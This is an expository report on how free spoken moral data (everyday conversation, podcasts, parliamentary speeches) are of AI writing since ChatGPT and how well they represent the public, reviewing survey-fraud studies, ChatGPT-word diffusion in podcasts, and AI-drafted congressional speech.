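# Spoken sources of moral views since ChatGPT: how free they are of AI writing and how well they represent the public

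## What counts as moral speech with little AI in it

Moral data are recorded statements in which people judge, justify, blame, forgive or say what ought to be done. Social scientists collect them to study human values, and artificial intelligence (AI) companies use them to train and test their systems. Researchers could usually assume that a person had composed such a statement until November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot that runs on a language model (an AI system that produces text). Chatbots have since drafted or polished an unknown share of what people type. Researchers who want new evidence of human moral views therefore look to speech: everyday conversation, parliamentary debate, court testimony, citizens' assemblies, interviews and focus groups.

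Moral data can be very short. A woman tells a friend that her neighbour was wrong to leave his dog outside all night. A father asks a judge to keep his son out of prison because the young man has a baby to support. A member of parliament explains that she voted against a benefits bill because it would punish children for their parents' choices. These are a verdict, a plea for mercy and a reason for a vote, and a listener could disagree with any of them on moral grounds.

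A statement can contain a moral word without making a moral judgment, as when someone mentions the Ministry of Justice. *The Moralization Corpus* (2025), a collection of moralising passages from several kinds of text, started from a dictionary of moral words but kept only passages that tied a moral value to a demand and to the people concerned. Moral speech in the wider sense also includes forgiveness and excuses, which may demand nothing of anyone. Even so, moral speech is a small part of what people say. *The Illinois Social Attitudes Aggregate Corpus (ISAAC)* (2026), a study of comments on the discussion site Reddit, cites estimates of 2% to 5% for recordings of everyday speech and for social media posts that users had donated to research.

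### What researchers do with moral data

One use is to measure public values. The ISAAC researchers, for example, drew 500 comments on sexuality from each month between 2007 and 2023 and compared them with national public opinion over the same years.

A second use is to test whether a language model judges as people do. Wu and Dreher (2026), in *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models*, took a story from a published study in which two groups, of 125 and 742 people, had assessed a physician who either kept silent about fraudulent billing or reported it. They gave the story to five models and compared the models' ratings with the human ones. Other tests use judgments from the internet. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) uses posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were at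 fault. The model has to choose one of five verdicts.

Developers also train models on moral data. *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (2021) describes Delphi, a model trained on 1.7 million judgments of everyday situations that crowdworkers (people paid to do small online tasks) had labelled. More recently, OpenAI asked about 1,000 people in 19 countries to rank chatbot answers and write down what a good answer should do. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes how the company then adopted some changes to the document that sets out how its models should behave. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) turns the participants' written criteria into a scoring scheme for models.

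AI-written text is unsuitable for all of these uses, because each depends on the statement having come from a person. Suppose a chatbot wrote a fifth of the answers to a survey on criminal punishment. The published result would partly measure the chatbot's tendencies, and nothing in the data file would mark which answers it wrote. A developer who tested a new model against those answers would partly be comparing it with a similar model, so some of the agreement would be with the chatbot rather than with people. If the developer then trained the new model on the answers, it would pick up the chatbot's habits.

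A larger sample does not fix this, because the models' tendencies lean in particular directions. The models in Wu and Dreher's study ranked the physician's choices much as people did, but attributed kinder motives to the physician. Human raters thought a physician who reported the fraud was no more motivated to help others than one who kept silent, and suspected somewhat more hostility. All five models rated the reporting physician's wish to help higher, by 0.65 to 3.52 points on a six-point scale, and showed little or no consistent rise in hostility. Models can also be too definite. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of the field, describes a test on dilemmas involving self-driving cars in which models expressed almost all-or-nothing preferences, while people had preferences of varying strength.

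Using AI to help with writing can also change the opinion expressed. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 100 people wrote an essay on whether money leads to happiness, and about half were allowed to use a chatbot. The share of essays that took no side was 68.9% higher among heavy users of the chatbot than in the group without AI. Participants decided how much to use it, so part of that gap may reflect who chooses to use it heavily. Another experiment avoided this problem by giving models 86 essays that students had written in 2021 and comparing the models' edits with the students' own revisions. Even when the models were told to correct only the grammar, their edits changed the meaning, and tended to change it in the same direction across essays. A respondent who asks a chatbot only to tidy up a moral opinion may therefore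 submit a slightly different one.

### Why typed text is no longer safe

Most of the studies described so far use typed text, which is cheap to collect and easy to search but now contains a good deal of AI writing. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) sampled more than 5 million web pages and corrected for errors in the programs that classify text as human or AI-written. They estimate that about 24% of pages in August 2026 contained text that AI had generated or edited, up from almost none before 2022. The share was 11.6% on the most heavily linked sites and 27.5% on the least linked, which include small businesses, local organisations and personal pages.

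Social media also contain AI writing. Wu, Ng and colleagues (2026), in *AI writing on social media is associated with greater engagement and productivity*, cite an estimate that AI generates more than 40% of long posts on LinkedIn, the professional networking site. The share is probably lower for posts about moral questions, because in their own sample the people who used AI most wrote about politics in 1.6% of their posts, compared with 5.9% for those who used it least.

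In a survey, the researcher can choose the question and ask respondents to answer it themselves. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (Xu and Malkin, 2026) tested how far respondents do so. In July and August 2025, Xu and Malkin recruited 250 people in the United States through Prolific and Amazon Mechanical Turk, two services that supply paid participants. They ran a survey about drones and privacy under five conditions, with both multiple-choice and open-ended questions. The software logged keystrokes, copying and pasting. Xu and Malkin suspected AI use if a participant copied survey text and pasted in a passage from elsewhere, pasted something for every open-ended question, or admitted to using AI.

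| Platform | Condition | Participants | Suspected AI use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prolific | Five-minute survey | 50 | 8% |
| Prolific | Ten-minute survey | 50 | 2% |
| Prolific | Five minutes, with a request not to use AI | 50 | 0% |
| Mechanical Turk | Five-minute survey | 49 | 83.7% |
| Mechanical Turk | Five minutes, copying and pasting disabled | 51 | at least 27.5% |

The differences among the Prolific groups are too small to mean much with 50 people in each. The gap between the two platforms is large enough to be meaningful, but about 41% of the Mechanical Turk participants in the ordinary five-minute survey had closely related internet addresses. Some of them may have been working together, so the 83.7% figure may reflect organised operators more than ordinary workers. Even with copy and paste disabled, 29.4% of the participants in that group gave answers that were useless for other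 reasons, such as "yes" in reply to an open question.

Xu and Malkin had no independent proof of who had used AI, so they compared suspected AI answers with the rest. The two groups still differed clearly. On an open-ended question about how drone operators should handle people's data, the suspected answers had a median length of 31 words, against 12 for the others, and covered four themes where the others typically covered one. They were also more alike in wording and meaning. Only 11.1% of them asked for the data to be deleted, compared with 29.6% of the others, so including them lowers the share of answers that ask for deletion. In an attention check that asked participants whom they would like to have dinner with, 16 of the 46 suspected AI users named a scientist (Alan Turing was a favourite), while only one of the other participants did.

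*Generative AI Meets Open-Ended Survey Responses* (Zhang, Xu and Alvero, 2025) found a higher figure for Prolific, where 34% of participants reported using language models to help them answer open-ended questions. The two results are closer than they look, because Zhang and colleagues asked about people's survey work in general, while Xu and Malkin watched for AI in a single short survey. *AI-Generated Survey Responses Could Make Research Less Accurate* (Zulkey, 2024), an account of the Zhang study, reports that about a quarter of the roughly 800 participants used AI sometimes and fewer than 10% very frequently. Neither figure is secure, since every Prolific participant in Xu and Malkin's surveys denied using AI, including those whose pasting showed that they had.

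Zhang and colleagues also compared AI text with human answers from three studies that predate ChatGPT. The AI answers were more uniform and more positive, especially about social groups. The human answers were more concrete and emotional, and sometimes dehumanising. Researchers who study prejudice or blame need this material, which is missing from the AI answers.

AI text of this sort already reaches research data. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 155 researchers, mostly in language technology. Of the 100 who had collected free-text answers from crowdworkers, 44 had noticed AI writing among them, and some of those 44 had kept it in the data without special treatment. Nine of the 155 researchers said they had used AI on the survey itself. Signs of AI writing have also appeared in typed online focus groups.

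Detection is unlikely to restore confidence, because the methods that worked in 2025 depended on a person copying and pasting. Wang, Mamaev and Leckie (2026), in *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys*, had an AI agent imitate individual respondents, including their writing style, through a whole survey. On a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect, the best existing detectors averaged 0.61. The researchers' own method, which uses patterns across all of a respondent's answers, reached 0.75. When set to wrongly flag 5% of real people, it caught 27.7% of the AI submissions.

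### Six routes into a spoken statement

One remedy that Zulkey's article mentions is to ask survey participants for a voice recording. Speaking does make it harder to hand in somebody else's paragraph. It does not keep AI out altogether. AI exposure is the extent to which AI contributed to a recorded statement, and a spoken statement can acquire it by six routes:

- Drafting: AI writes the words and the speaker delivers them. Abdulhai and colleagues point to a 2025 account of speeches in the UK Parliament that came from language models.
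- Rehearsal: AI helps the speaker prepare. In a test exchange that Hitzig and colleagues published, a parent wants to talk to a child about the family's beliefs on being gay. A version of GPT-5, one of OpenAI's models, replied with short scripts, then offered to write a word-for-word one and to role-play the child's likely questions.
- Live prompting: AI assists during the talk. The Law Gazette reported on a claimant in an English court who received coaching through smart glasses while under cross-examination. The judge did not decide who was coaching him, so the case shows only that live prompting is possible.
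- Questioning: AI briefs the speakers, moderates their discussion or interviews them. Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI* draws on conversations that tens of thousands of people held with an AI interviewer. Anthropic is the company that makes the chatbot Claude.
- Record-making: AI transcribes, edits or summarises what people said. Chile's Chamber of Deputies transcribes its sessions with Whisper, a speech recognition system from OpenAI, according to the IPU's *AI transcription in parliaments*, a guide from the Inter-Parliamentary Union.
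- Uptake: the speaker has absorbed AI's words or opinions. A podcast guest who says "delve" may have caught it from a chatbot, since the word became more common in podcasts after ChatGPT's release, as *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) notes.

Of these routes, drafting can replace both a person's wording and their reasoning. An AI interviewer doesn't change the person's wording but determines what they talk about. Record-making can alter the statement of someone who has never used a chatbot, but researchers can check the record against the original recording if it survives. Rehearsal and uptake happen before recording starts, and usually the only evidence of them is what the speaker is willing to say.

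How free speech is of AI writing depends a good deal on whether it is prepared or unscripted. In prepared speech, the speaker reads or recites words that somebody composed beforehand. In unscripted speech, the speaker composes the words while talking, which closes the drafting route but leaves the other five at least partly open. Many recordings contain both. *Model Misalignment and Language Change* (2025), a study of podcasts, warns that scripted advertisements in the middle of an episode were hard to remove and that hosts may write their questions in advance, though the discussion that follows is mostly spontaneous. Listeners cannot always tell the difference, because a speaker who has memorized a text may sound unscripted.

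A chatbot can influence an unscripted speech before it begins, as an invented example illustrates. Helen, a retired teacher, wants to speak at a town meeting about a bill to legalise euthanasia. A week beforehand, she asks a chatbot what people say on each side. One argument in the reply is new to her and seems right to her: patients who fear being a burden may come to feel that they have a duty to die. She practises over two evenings with the chatbot playing a supporter of the bill, and on its advice she drops an angry remark about the hospital where her husband died. At the meeting she speaks without notes. She hesitates, loses her thread, restarts a sentence and chooses her words as she goes.

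A detector that labelled the transcript as human-written would be correct, because Helen composed every sentence. But her main argument came from a chatbot, as did the decision to leave out her anger, which someone studying moral views would have wanted to hear. Her speech is unscripted, but it was exposed to AI through both rehearsal and uptake. If the next person at the microphone reads from a sheet he wrote himself without a chatbot, his speech is prepared but may have less AI in it than hers. Whether Helen's opinion is any less her own is a separate question, since people have always taken arguments from newspapers, clergy and friends.

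The fact that someone said something aloud therefore settles little by itself. For any setting where people talk about right and wrong, we need to ask how insulated it is from AI and whom it represents. Its insulation depends on which of the six routes are open there and how much evidence there is that people have used them. Even a well-insulated setting may suffer from selection bias, the error that arises when the people heard differ from the population they are supposed to represent.

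Removing AI writing from a sample can make it less representative of the public. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, participants who were male, Black, Republican, college-educated or new to Prolific were more likely than others to say that they had used AI. Discarding every AI-assisted answer would therefore remove people in these groups disproportionately.

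## Everyday conversation and podcasts

AI is less likely to have drafted what people say in everyday conversation than most other speech, because they have no script and don't usually stop to ask a chatbot what to say next. But everyday conversation mostly happens in private and leaves no record, so collecting it takes researchers some effort.

### How researchers record everyday talk

One tool for recording everyday conversation is the Electronically Activated Recorder (EAR), now a smartphone app. A volunteer carries the phone from morning to night, and the app records a short stretch of nearby sound several times an hour. Researchers later transcribe the speech. Because the app sets the recording times, the volunteer can't select conversations that make a good impression.

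*The paucity of morality in everyday talk* (Atari, Mehl and colleagues, 2023) used EAR recordings to find out how often people talk about right and wrong. At least three trained research assistants read each of 50,961 transcribed snippets from 542 people in the United States and decided whether it had moral content. If it did, they chose among ten labels from moral foundations theory, which sorts moral concerns into five pairs: care and harm, fairness and cheating, loyalty and betrayal, authority and subversion, and purity and degradation. An extra label covered general words such as "right", "wrong" and "bad".

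Only 4.7% of the snippets had moral content. The ten labels accounted for 3.9% and the general words for another 0.8%.

People think they talk about morality much more than this. Atari and colleagues asked 581 people on Mechanical Turk to estimate how much of their daily conversation touched on morality, and the average across four versions of the question was 21.5%. They suggest that a few memorable examples inflate such estimates, and that people like to present themselves as moral. The units also differ, since most of the questions asked about conversations and the recordings consist of snippets. If two friends talk for half an hour, including two minutes about a neighbour's affair, their conversation touched on morality, but most snippets from it would not.

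The researchers also found moral content in 2.2% of 111,886 private Facebook posts. That figure is less reliable, because a program labelled most of the posts and the people who labelled its training examples agreed with one another less than those who read the snippets did.

Since 4.7% of the snippets were moral, a researcher would have to transcribe about 213,000 snippets of everyday talk to obtain 10,000 moral ones. The volunteers supplied 94 snippets each on average, four or five of them moral, so that would take about 2,260 volunteers.

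Even this may be too optimistic, because the labels were applied loosely. One published example of "care" is a speaker telling someone "I love you too sweet pea", and an example of "degradation" is a remark that something looks disgusting. Neither remark is a judgment of what anyone did. Snippets also start and stop at random, so they can include a verdict without the reasons for it. In another example, a man is in prison in Virginia "because of what he did", but the snippet ends before we learn what that was.

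The volunteers came from four earlier projects:

| Group | People | Place | Recording period | Snippets (approx.) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy adults in a meditation study | 208 | Atlanta | One weekend before and one after the eight-week programme | 17,300 |
| Women with breast cancer, and their partners | 105 | Tucson | One weekend | 9,800 |
| Adults recently separated from a spouse | 122 | Tucson | Three weekends over four months | 16,900 |
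| Adults aged 65 to 90 | 107 | Tucson | Five days, including weekdays | 7,000 |

These were convenience samples, chosen because Atari and colleagues already had access to them. Purity came up more often than fairness, contrary to most earlier findings. The researchers attribute this largely to the meditation group, whose members may have talked more about spiritual matters. Young parents or factory workers might voice a different mix of moral concerns, and more or fewer of them overall.

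### Recordings made since ChatGPT

All four groups made their recordings before ChatGPT existed. That rules out AI drafting, but the recordings also contain no moral views from the years since. Comparable newer collections are few and small.

In *Before You Say It* (2026), a study on predicting what people will say, 14 fluent English speakers wore a smartwatch for 7 to 10 days and received $100 each. When the watch detected speech, it sent clips of two to three minutes to AI software that transcribed them and marked which words were the wearer's. The system then replaced names with labels and deleted the audio. This protects the speakers, but it means nobody can check the transcripts against the recordings. The researchers also removed "um", false starts and repetitions, which might have helped a later reader tell that a person was composing the words while talking.

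Another possible source is audio from recorders that young children wear for whole days. *Fifteen Years of Child-Centered Long-Form Recordings* (Peurey, Lavechin and colleagues, 2025) explains that these recordings capture what children say and hear with little interference from an observer. They presumably include a good deal of scolding and explaining by parents. But researchers collect them to study how children learn language, and they are so long that software has to do most of the annotation, which introduces several kinds of errors.

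No collection made since ChatGPT appears to include as many people as the EAR study, which had 542. Researchers who want large amounts of recent unscripted speech have mostly used podcasts, which are public and plentiful. But a podcast is a performance for an audience, and reports of the research can confuse it with ordinary conversation. Axios' *AI is changing how we write and speak* (2026) described a rise in "everyday conversation" of words that ChatGPT uses especially often, although the underlying study had used podcasts and academic talks.

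### Tracking ChatGPT's favourite words

Even podcasters who compose their words as they speak can pick up language from AI. The largest study of this is *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication* (Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues, 2024), which the researchers have since extended with recordings up to April 2026.

They began with 360,445 academic talks on YouTube and found that "delve", a word ChatGPT was notorious for overusing, had become more common after ChatGPT's release. But academics often read from a text, which a chatbot may have written, so the researchers turned to podcasts. They first collected 771,591 transcribed episodes, then replaced these with a larger collection.

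They filtered the second collection in two steps. First, they kept only episodes in which at least two speakers took turns at least four times during a ten-minute stretch from the middle. Then they used a program to classify the talk as spontaneous or not from its sound. They had trained the program on 399 episodes that three people rated from "clearly scripted" to "clearly spontaneous" by counting hesitations, repetitions and corrections. It was right about 90% of the time on episodes held back for testing. The filters left 824,634 episodes, or 737,083 hours of talk.

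Next the researchers needed a measure of which words ChatGPT prefers. They took texts that people had written before ChatGPT, asked several of OpenAI's models to polish or rephrase them, and counted how many documents contained each word before and after. Each word's "GPT score" compares its odds in the two versions:

score = ln[p(AI) ÷ (1 − p(AI))] − ln[p(human) ÷ (1 − p(human))]

Here p is the share of documents that contain the word. Suppose a word appears in 2 of 1,000 original abstracts and in 60 of the 1,000 model-edited versions. The odds rise from 2/998 to 60/940, which is about 32 times higher, and the natural logarithm of 32 is about 3.5. A word that is equally common in both sets scores about zero. "Delve" had the highest score, above 4.

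### The synthetic control method

A rise in "delve" after November 2022 would not by itself show that ChatGPT caused it, because word use also changes for other reasons. To measure ChatGPT's effect, we need to estimate how often podcasters would have said "delve" if it had not been released. Economists faced the same kind of problem when they studied California's tobacco control programme. They built a "synthetic" California, a weighted average of other states whose cigarette sales had followed California's before the programme began. They then estimated the programme's effect from the gap in sales between the real and synthetic states after it began.

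Yakura and colleagues did this with words. For each word they studied, they looked for "donor" words whose use had followed a similar path in the six years before ChatGPT. They excluded the 20 words closest in meaning, since a podcaster who starts saying "delve" may say "explore" less. They also kept only donors with a GPT score near zero, which ChatGPT was unlikely to have affected. A program then chose non-negative weights, adding up to one, that made the blend of donors match the word's past use as closely as possible. The synthetic "delve" is 24% "arc", 20% "dose", 16% "convey", 12% "trauma" and 11% "Mars", and the rest is a few other words. These words are unrelated in meaning to "delve", but their combined use had risen and fallen as its use did.

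To test whether the gap could be chance, the researchers repeated the procedure on each of 100 donor words, as if ChatGPT had favoured that word instead. In science and technology podcasts, "delve" departed from its synthetic version more sharply than any of the 100 did, relative to how well each word had matched its synthetic version beforehand. That gives a p-value of 1/101, or about 0.01.

The table shows how far use of "delve" was above or below its synthetic version in months 13 to 18 after ChatGPT's release and in the six months to April 2026.

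| Podcasts | Months 13–18 | p | November 2025 – April 2026 | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science and technology | +44% | 0.01 | −15% | 0.25 |
| Education | +32% | 0.06 | −11% | 0.49 |
| Business | +31% | 0.04 | −30% | 0.07 |
| Sample across categories | +9% | 0.22 | −35% | 0.05 |
| Sport | −7% | 0.66 | −38% | 0.21 |

The evidence for an early rise is convincing in science and technology podcasts, fairly convincing in business and borderline in education. Sports podcasts show no sign of it. By 2026 the rise had disappeared everywhere, and podcasters in general may now be saying "delve" less than they would have without ChatGPT.

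The reversal has at least two possible explanations. Journalists and social media users had made "delve" famous as a sign of AI writing, so speakers may have begun to avoid it. OpenAI's newer models also used the word less. When GPT-3.5 edited scientific abstracts, the odds of finding "delve" were about 380 times higher than in the originals, whereas GPT-5 used it less than the human writers had. Han (2026), in *When the Feature Pool Goes Algorithmic*, points out that both changes happened at about the same time, so the podcast data cannot separate their effects. Either way, a recent recording without "delve" is poor evidence that the speaker has had little contact with chatbots.

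Yakura and colleagues tracked 3,535 words in science and technology podcasts and looked most closely at the 36 with the highest GPT scores. After ChatGPT's release, growth in the use of 28 of these words sped up relative to their synthetic versions, clearly so for 13. Growth slowed for the other 8, clearly so for 2. The average change in growth was about 7% a year, against 1% for the whole vocabulary. Some of the words, including "boast", "meticulous" and "showcase", have stayed above their expected level. Words that ChatGPT avoids did not become rarer.

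### Can a chatbot change how someone speaks?

Podcast data cannot show what any one speaker had been reading or typing, so Yakura and colleagues also ran an experiment in which 496 people played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot. The researchers secretly instructed the chatbot to use one word from each of several pairs, such as "mug" rather than "cup" or "to repair" rather than "to fix", and chose the word at random for each player. After each round, the players described a picture aloud.

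The players then spent three minutes on arithmetic and visual puzzles before describing new pictures without the chatbot. They used the chatbot's word 58% of the time and the alternative 23% of the time. Only 15 of the 496 players had noticed anything odd about the chatbot's vocabulary.

The words people encountered were chosen at random, so this is good evidence that a chatbot can change people's spoken vocabulary without their noticing. The test came minutes later, so it provides little evidence of how long the change lasts. Saying "mug" instead of "cup" also leaves the speaker's meaning unchanged.

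People also pick up words from one another, and the researchers describe the size of the effect as comparable to that in human conversation. Blevins (2026), in *Accommodation Goes Both Ways*, similarly found that users in real typed conversations with ChatGPT, across eight languages, adapted their style to the chatbot about as much as people adapt to each other. Chatbots are unusual because so many people talk to the same few models.

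### Smaller studies of the same question

*Model Misalignment and Language Change* used fewer recordings and a simpler comparison. The researchers collected 22.1 million words from 17 science and technology podcasts, taking the same number of episodes from each podcast before and after 2022. They looked for 34 words that earlier research had linked to AI and found 20 of them.

For each word, they took the logarithm of the ratio of its frequency after 2022 to its frequency before. They then averaged these values, giving more weight to more common words, up to a limit. The average was 0.210 for the AI-associated words, a rise of about 23%. For a comparison group of synonyms it was 0.033, a rise of about 3%, which is small enough that it could be due to chance.

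The individual words were less consistent. Fourteen rose, but only five rose by a statistically significant amount, and one of the five was "align", which may have grown because of discussions about aligning AI with human values. "Realm" and "crucial", both supposedly typical of AI, fell significantly, by 18% and 25%. Yakura and colleagues found that "crucial" had risen relative to its synthetic version in the same genre of podcast. Both results can be true, because a word can decline and still be more common than its past use would predict, but the difference is a reason not to infer much from any one word.

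The mix of speakers also changed. Each podcast contributed equal numbers of episodes, but their lengths varied, and Lex Fridman's interview podcast supplied about 21% of the words in the earlier period and 31% in the later one. Some of the difference between the periods may therefore come from the larger share of words spoken by Fridman and his guests.

*The Impact of Large Language Models in Academia* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2024) compares writing with speech in the same profession, using more than 30,000 abstracts and 1,000 talks from machine learning conferences. The combined frequency of eight words that ChatGPT favours, including "significant", "crucial" and "comprehensive", rose in both, but less in the talks. We would expect this if AI writes some of the abstracts directly but mostly influences talks indirectly. Geng and colleagues acknowledge, though, that speakers may have used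 AI to prepare their talks or slides. They also ran several AI detectors, which found no significant difference between the years before and after ChatGPT, even in the abstracts. If a detector found no AI writing in a podcast transcript, that would therefore be weak evidence that the transcript was free of it.

Both podcast studies used only English, and research on other languages has so far mainly covered writing. *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages* (2026) found that a chat model overused words with similar meanings in many languages, and that such words had spread in news articles, though less than in scientific English.

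### From changed words to moral views

The podcast studies give reasonable evidence that AI has influenced how some people speak. How much this matters for moral data depends on what has changed.

Some of the words may still have come from scripts. The filter is right about nine times in ten, so it will let through some scripted episodes, as well as scripted advertisements inside spontaneous ones. It may also let through a guest who has rehearsed with a chatbot, as Helen did before her town meeting. This makes little difference to someone who wants speech with no AI influence, but it weakens the claim that speakers have made the words part of their own vocabulary.

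Ordinary language change is another possible cause, since many AI-associated words were already becoming more common before 2022. The 17-podcast study acknowledges that it cannot establish what would have happened without AI. Yakura and colleagues address this problem with the synthetic control, which they also tested using false release dates. For 28 dates early enough to keep ChatGPT out of the comparison, the average change among the 36 top words was close to zero. They still worry that ChatGPT may have affected the donor words too, in which case the synthetic control would not quite show how people would have spoken without ChatGPT.

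The affected words also make up a tiny part of what people say. In the later half of the 17-podcast collection, "delve" occurred 4.3 times per million words, or about once every 13 episodes. Deleting every "delve" and "meticulous" from a set of podcast transcripts would hardly change the moral opinions in it.

The 36 words with the highest GPT scores include "showcase", "innovative", "intricacies", "swift" and "thorough". None is a distinctively moral word like "unfair", "guilty", "duty" or "forgive". This is partly because the GPT scores in the main analysis came from edited scientific abstracts, which seldom involve blame or forgiveness. If ChatGPT tends to use particular phrases when discussing an affair or a broken promise, they would probably not appear on the list.

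None of these studies measured moral vocabulary separately, and there seems to be no published measurement of whether it has changed in unscripted speech since ChatGPT. The podcast collection is large enough to attempt one. Researchers could have models rewrite human accounts of quarrels and dilemmas, find the moral words that the models add or remove, and track how often those words appear in the podcast episodes over time. They would have to account for the news, since a war or a famous trial could also change how often people say "guilty". When Yakura and colleagues ranked words without regard to ChatGPT's preferences, the four words whose use fell most steeply were "pandemic", "vaccine", "corona" and "virus".

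Even a clear shift in the moral words people use would not be enough to show that their opinions had changed. Han makes the general point that people can come to share words without coming to think alike. A favoured word can also spread while speech as a whole stays as varied as before.

### Who gets recorded

Podcast speakers are people who want an audience and the guests they invite. Yakura and colleagues drew their episodes from a catalogue of about 4.4 million series, and no show supplied more than 0.5% of the conversational episodes, so a few popular shows do not dominate the collection. It still consists of English speakers with the time, equipment and confidence to talk in public. The smaller study covers a narrower group, because its researchers chose 17 popular podcasts about science and technology. They describe the speakers as roughly young to middle-aged people interested in technology,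 and they doubt that rural sermons would show the same changes.

Sermons are largely missing from the bigger collection too. In the first round of collection, only 16.2% of the religious episodes had enough back-and-forth to count as conversation, compared with 60% to 75% in most other categories. The researchers then stopped targeting religious podcasts. That was sensible for a study of spontaneous speech, but preachers talk about right and wrong as part of their job, and anyone who reused the episodes as moral data would have little of their speech.

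The people who wore recorders were more ordinary in that they weren't speaking to an audience. But all 542 lived in the United States, most of them around one city in Arizona, and about 63% were women. Three of the four groups recorded only at weekends, so the snippets contain little of what people say to colleagues or a boss. Everyone had also agreed to wear a microphone in their private lives, and people with something to hide or a partner who objected would probably have refused.

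## Parliamentary debates

Most parliaments publish nearly everything their members say, with names and dates, so researchers don't have to recruit people to record. The records go back long before ChatGPT. Members argue about prison sentences, welfare, war and abortion, and they have to give reasons in front of people who disagree. But they often read out words written by someone else, who may now use a chatbot.

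### From staff draft to official record

An aide often gathers facts and party arguments for a prepared speech and writes a draft. The member may change it, perhaps adding a story about a constituent, and then reads it in the chamber. This was normal long before AI. Smith (2026), in *MPs increasingly relying on digital asbestos* ("asbestos" refers to AI), complains that Canadian members depend on talking points from their leaders' offices, and that on certain bills backbenchers can read out speeches written by civil servants. When a chatbot drafts such a speech, it replaces the words of an aide or official rather than the member's own. These speeches were never very good evidence of how members reason, but until late 2022 a person almost certainly wrote them.

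The Washington Post's *Chatbots are doing the work of Congress with little oversight* draws on interviews with more than two dozen US lawmakers and staff members. Some offices use AI to write speeches and prepare questions for hearings. One Democratic aide's office has been exploring whether a chatbot given the member's past statements can write in the member's voice. Senator Elissa Slotkin's office lets staff use AI to speed up their work but not to produce floor speeches. Neither chamber enforces its rules on AI much, so how much AI is used in a speech depends largely on the office it came from. The official record does not show what each office allows.

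The choice of chatbot may also affect which speeches AI writes. The House of Representatives has bought 6,000 licences for Microsoft's Copilot, which will not generate criticism of parties or politicians. An aide who wants to condemn an opponent has to use another chatbot or write the attack without AI.

Interventions are harder to draft in advance. In the UK House of Commons, a member who wants to interrupt asks whoever is speaking to give way, then makes a brief point or asks a question. The intervention usually responds to what was just said, and the person who gave way has to answer at once. Members can still prepare an intervention beforehand, but they can't know exactly when they will use it or what the reply will be.

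Oral questions are partly scripted. A member submits the first question days ahead, and civil servants draft the minister's answer. The member can then ask a follow-up without notice, but many follow-ups are written beforehand, and ministers carry folders of suggested replies. AI may therefore have helped write both sides of an exchange that sounds spontaneous.

Members who decide to speak only once a debate is under way can still use AI. On 2 June 2026 a Canadian member told the House of Commons that he had grown bored during a debate, photographed the motion, asked AI what it thought and was about to read out the response, according to the transcript on openparliament.ca (2026). The record shows his use of AI only because he announced it.

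The record can also contain words that nobody spoke. The *Congressional Record*, the official report of the US Congress, has a section called Extensions of Remarks, where members of the House submit congratulations, commentary and newspaper articles in writing. *Who Uses AI in Congress?* (Decker, 2026) recounts that members could once alter the record so freely that it included whole speeches they had never delivered. Official reporters also tidy up what members say, so a spontaneous reply can look as polished in print as one read from a script.

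### Why estimates for the US Congress differ

Decker ran the entire *Congressional Record* since January 2023 through Pangram, a commercial AI detector. Pangram classified about 3% of floor speeches and 26% of Extensions of Remarks as largely AI-written. Researchers who treat the whole record as speech will therefore collect a lot of AI writing that they could avoid by leaving out the Extensions.

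Much of this writing seems to be praise. *How does congressmember use AI*, a study of words that chatbots overuse, found those words mostly in Extensions of Remarks and one-minute speeches, which House members often use to honour a local artist, firefighter or retiree. Members of both parties praised different people for an "unwavering" commitment, or called their lives "a testament" to some virtue. The policy speeches among its examples mostly concerned uncontroversial bills. Many researchers want debates in which speakers weigh one person's claims against another's, and tributes like these seldom do that, although praise is a moral judgment.

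*Likely AI Language Surged Across the Congressional Record* (Gillham, 2026) reports higher figures for floor speech. Gillham runs Originality.ai, which sells AI detectors. The company's detector classified 8.4% of 13,338 floor turns (a turn is one member's continuous contribution) as likely AI in 2025, and 12.2% of 8,050 turns in 2026 up to 17 August.

Part of the gap between 3% and 8.4% comes from which turns Gillham and Decker counted. Gillham left out turns of 100 words or fewer, which include many procedural remarks that nobody would ask a chatbot to write. Decker mentions no minimum length. Suppose a day's record has 1,000 turns, half of them short, and a detector flags 40 long turns and no short ones. The rate is 4% of all turns but 8% of the long ones. Short turns are common in other parliaments too. In *ParliaBench*, Koniaris, Tsipi and Tsanakas (2025) assembled 447,778 speeches from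 the UK Parliament with a median length of 99 words, so Gillham's rule would exclude about half of them.

Decker's collection also begins earlier, only weeks after ChatGPT's release, while Gillham's begins in 2025, when many more offices were using chatbots. Decker's 3% includes only speeches that were largely AI-written. Adding those with some AI assistance almost doubles the apparent use of AI, bringing it closer to Gillham's figure for 2025.

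The rest of the gap may come from the detectors. Gillham's detector gives each turn a confidence score, and Gillham counted every turn that scored at least 0.5, so the percentage depends on that cut-off. Neither Decker nor Gillham reports how often their detector flagged congressional speeches from before ChatGPT, so it is hard to tell which figure is more accurate.

Gillham found a higher rate of likely AI writing among Republicans than Democrats in both chambers. In 2026 the rates in the House were 19.3% for Republicans and 10.8% for Democrats, and in the Senate they were 9.6% for Republicans and 3.3% for Democrats. Discarding every flagged turn would make the remaining speech lean more Democratic.

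### Does AI make speeches more progressive?

Decker also had the chatbot Claude rate the political views in texts from liberal to conservative on several scales, including one for social issues. In both parties, AI-written texts were more socially progressive than the others, even after Decker accounted for each member's ideology. The difference was 30% of the gap between the parties.

This doesn't establish that AI changed anyone's position. Decker thinks the result probably reflects the writing style of AI companies' models, together with unobserved differences in which texts staff give to AI. An aide might write a speech on abortion by hand and ask a chatbot for a tribute to the founder of a women's shelter. The AI-written text would be more progressive even if the chatbot added no opinion. Decker found a smaller difference in the text of bills, but it seemed to come from resolutions rather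 than substantive legislation.

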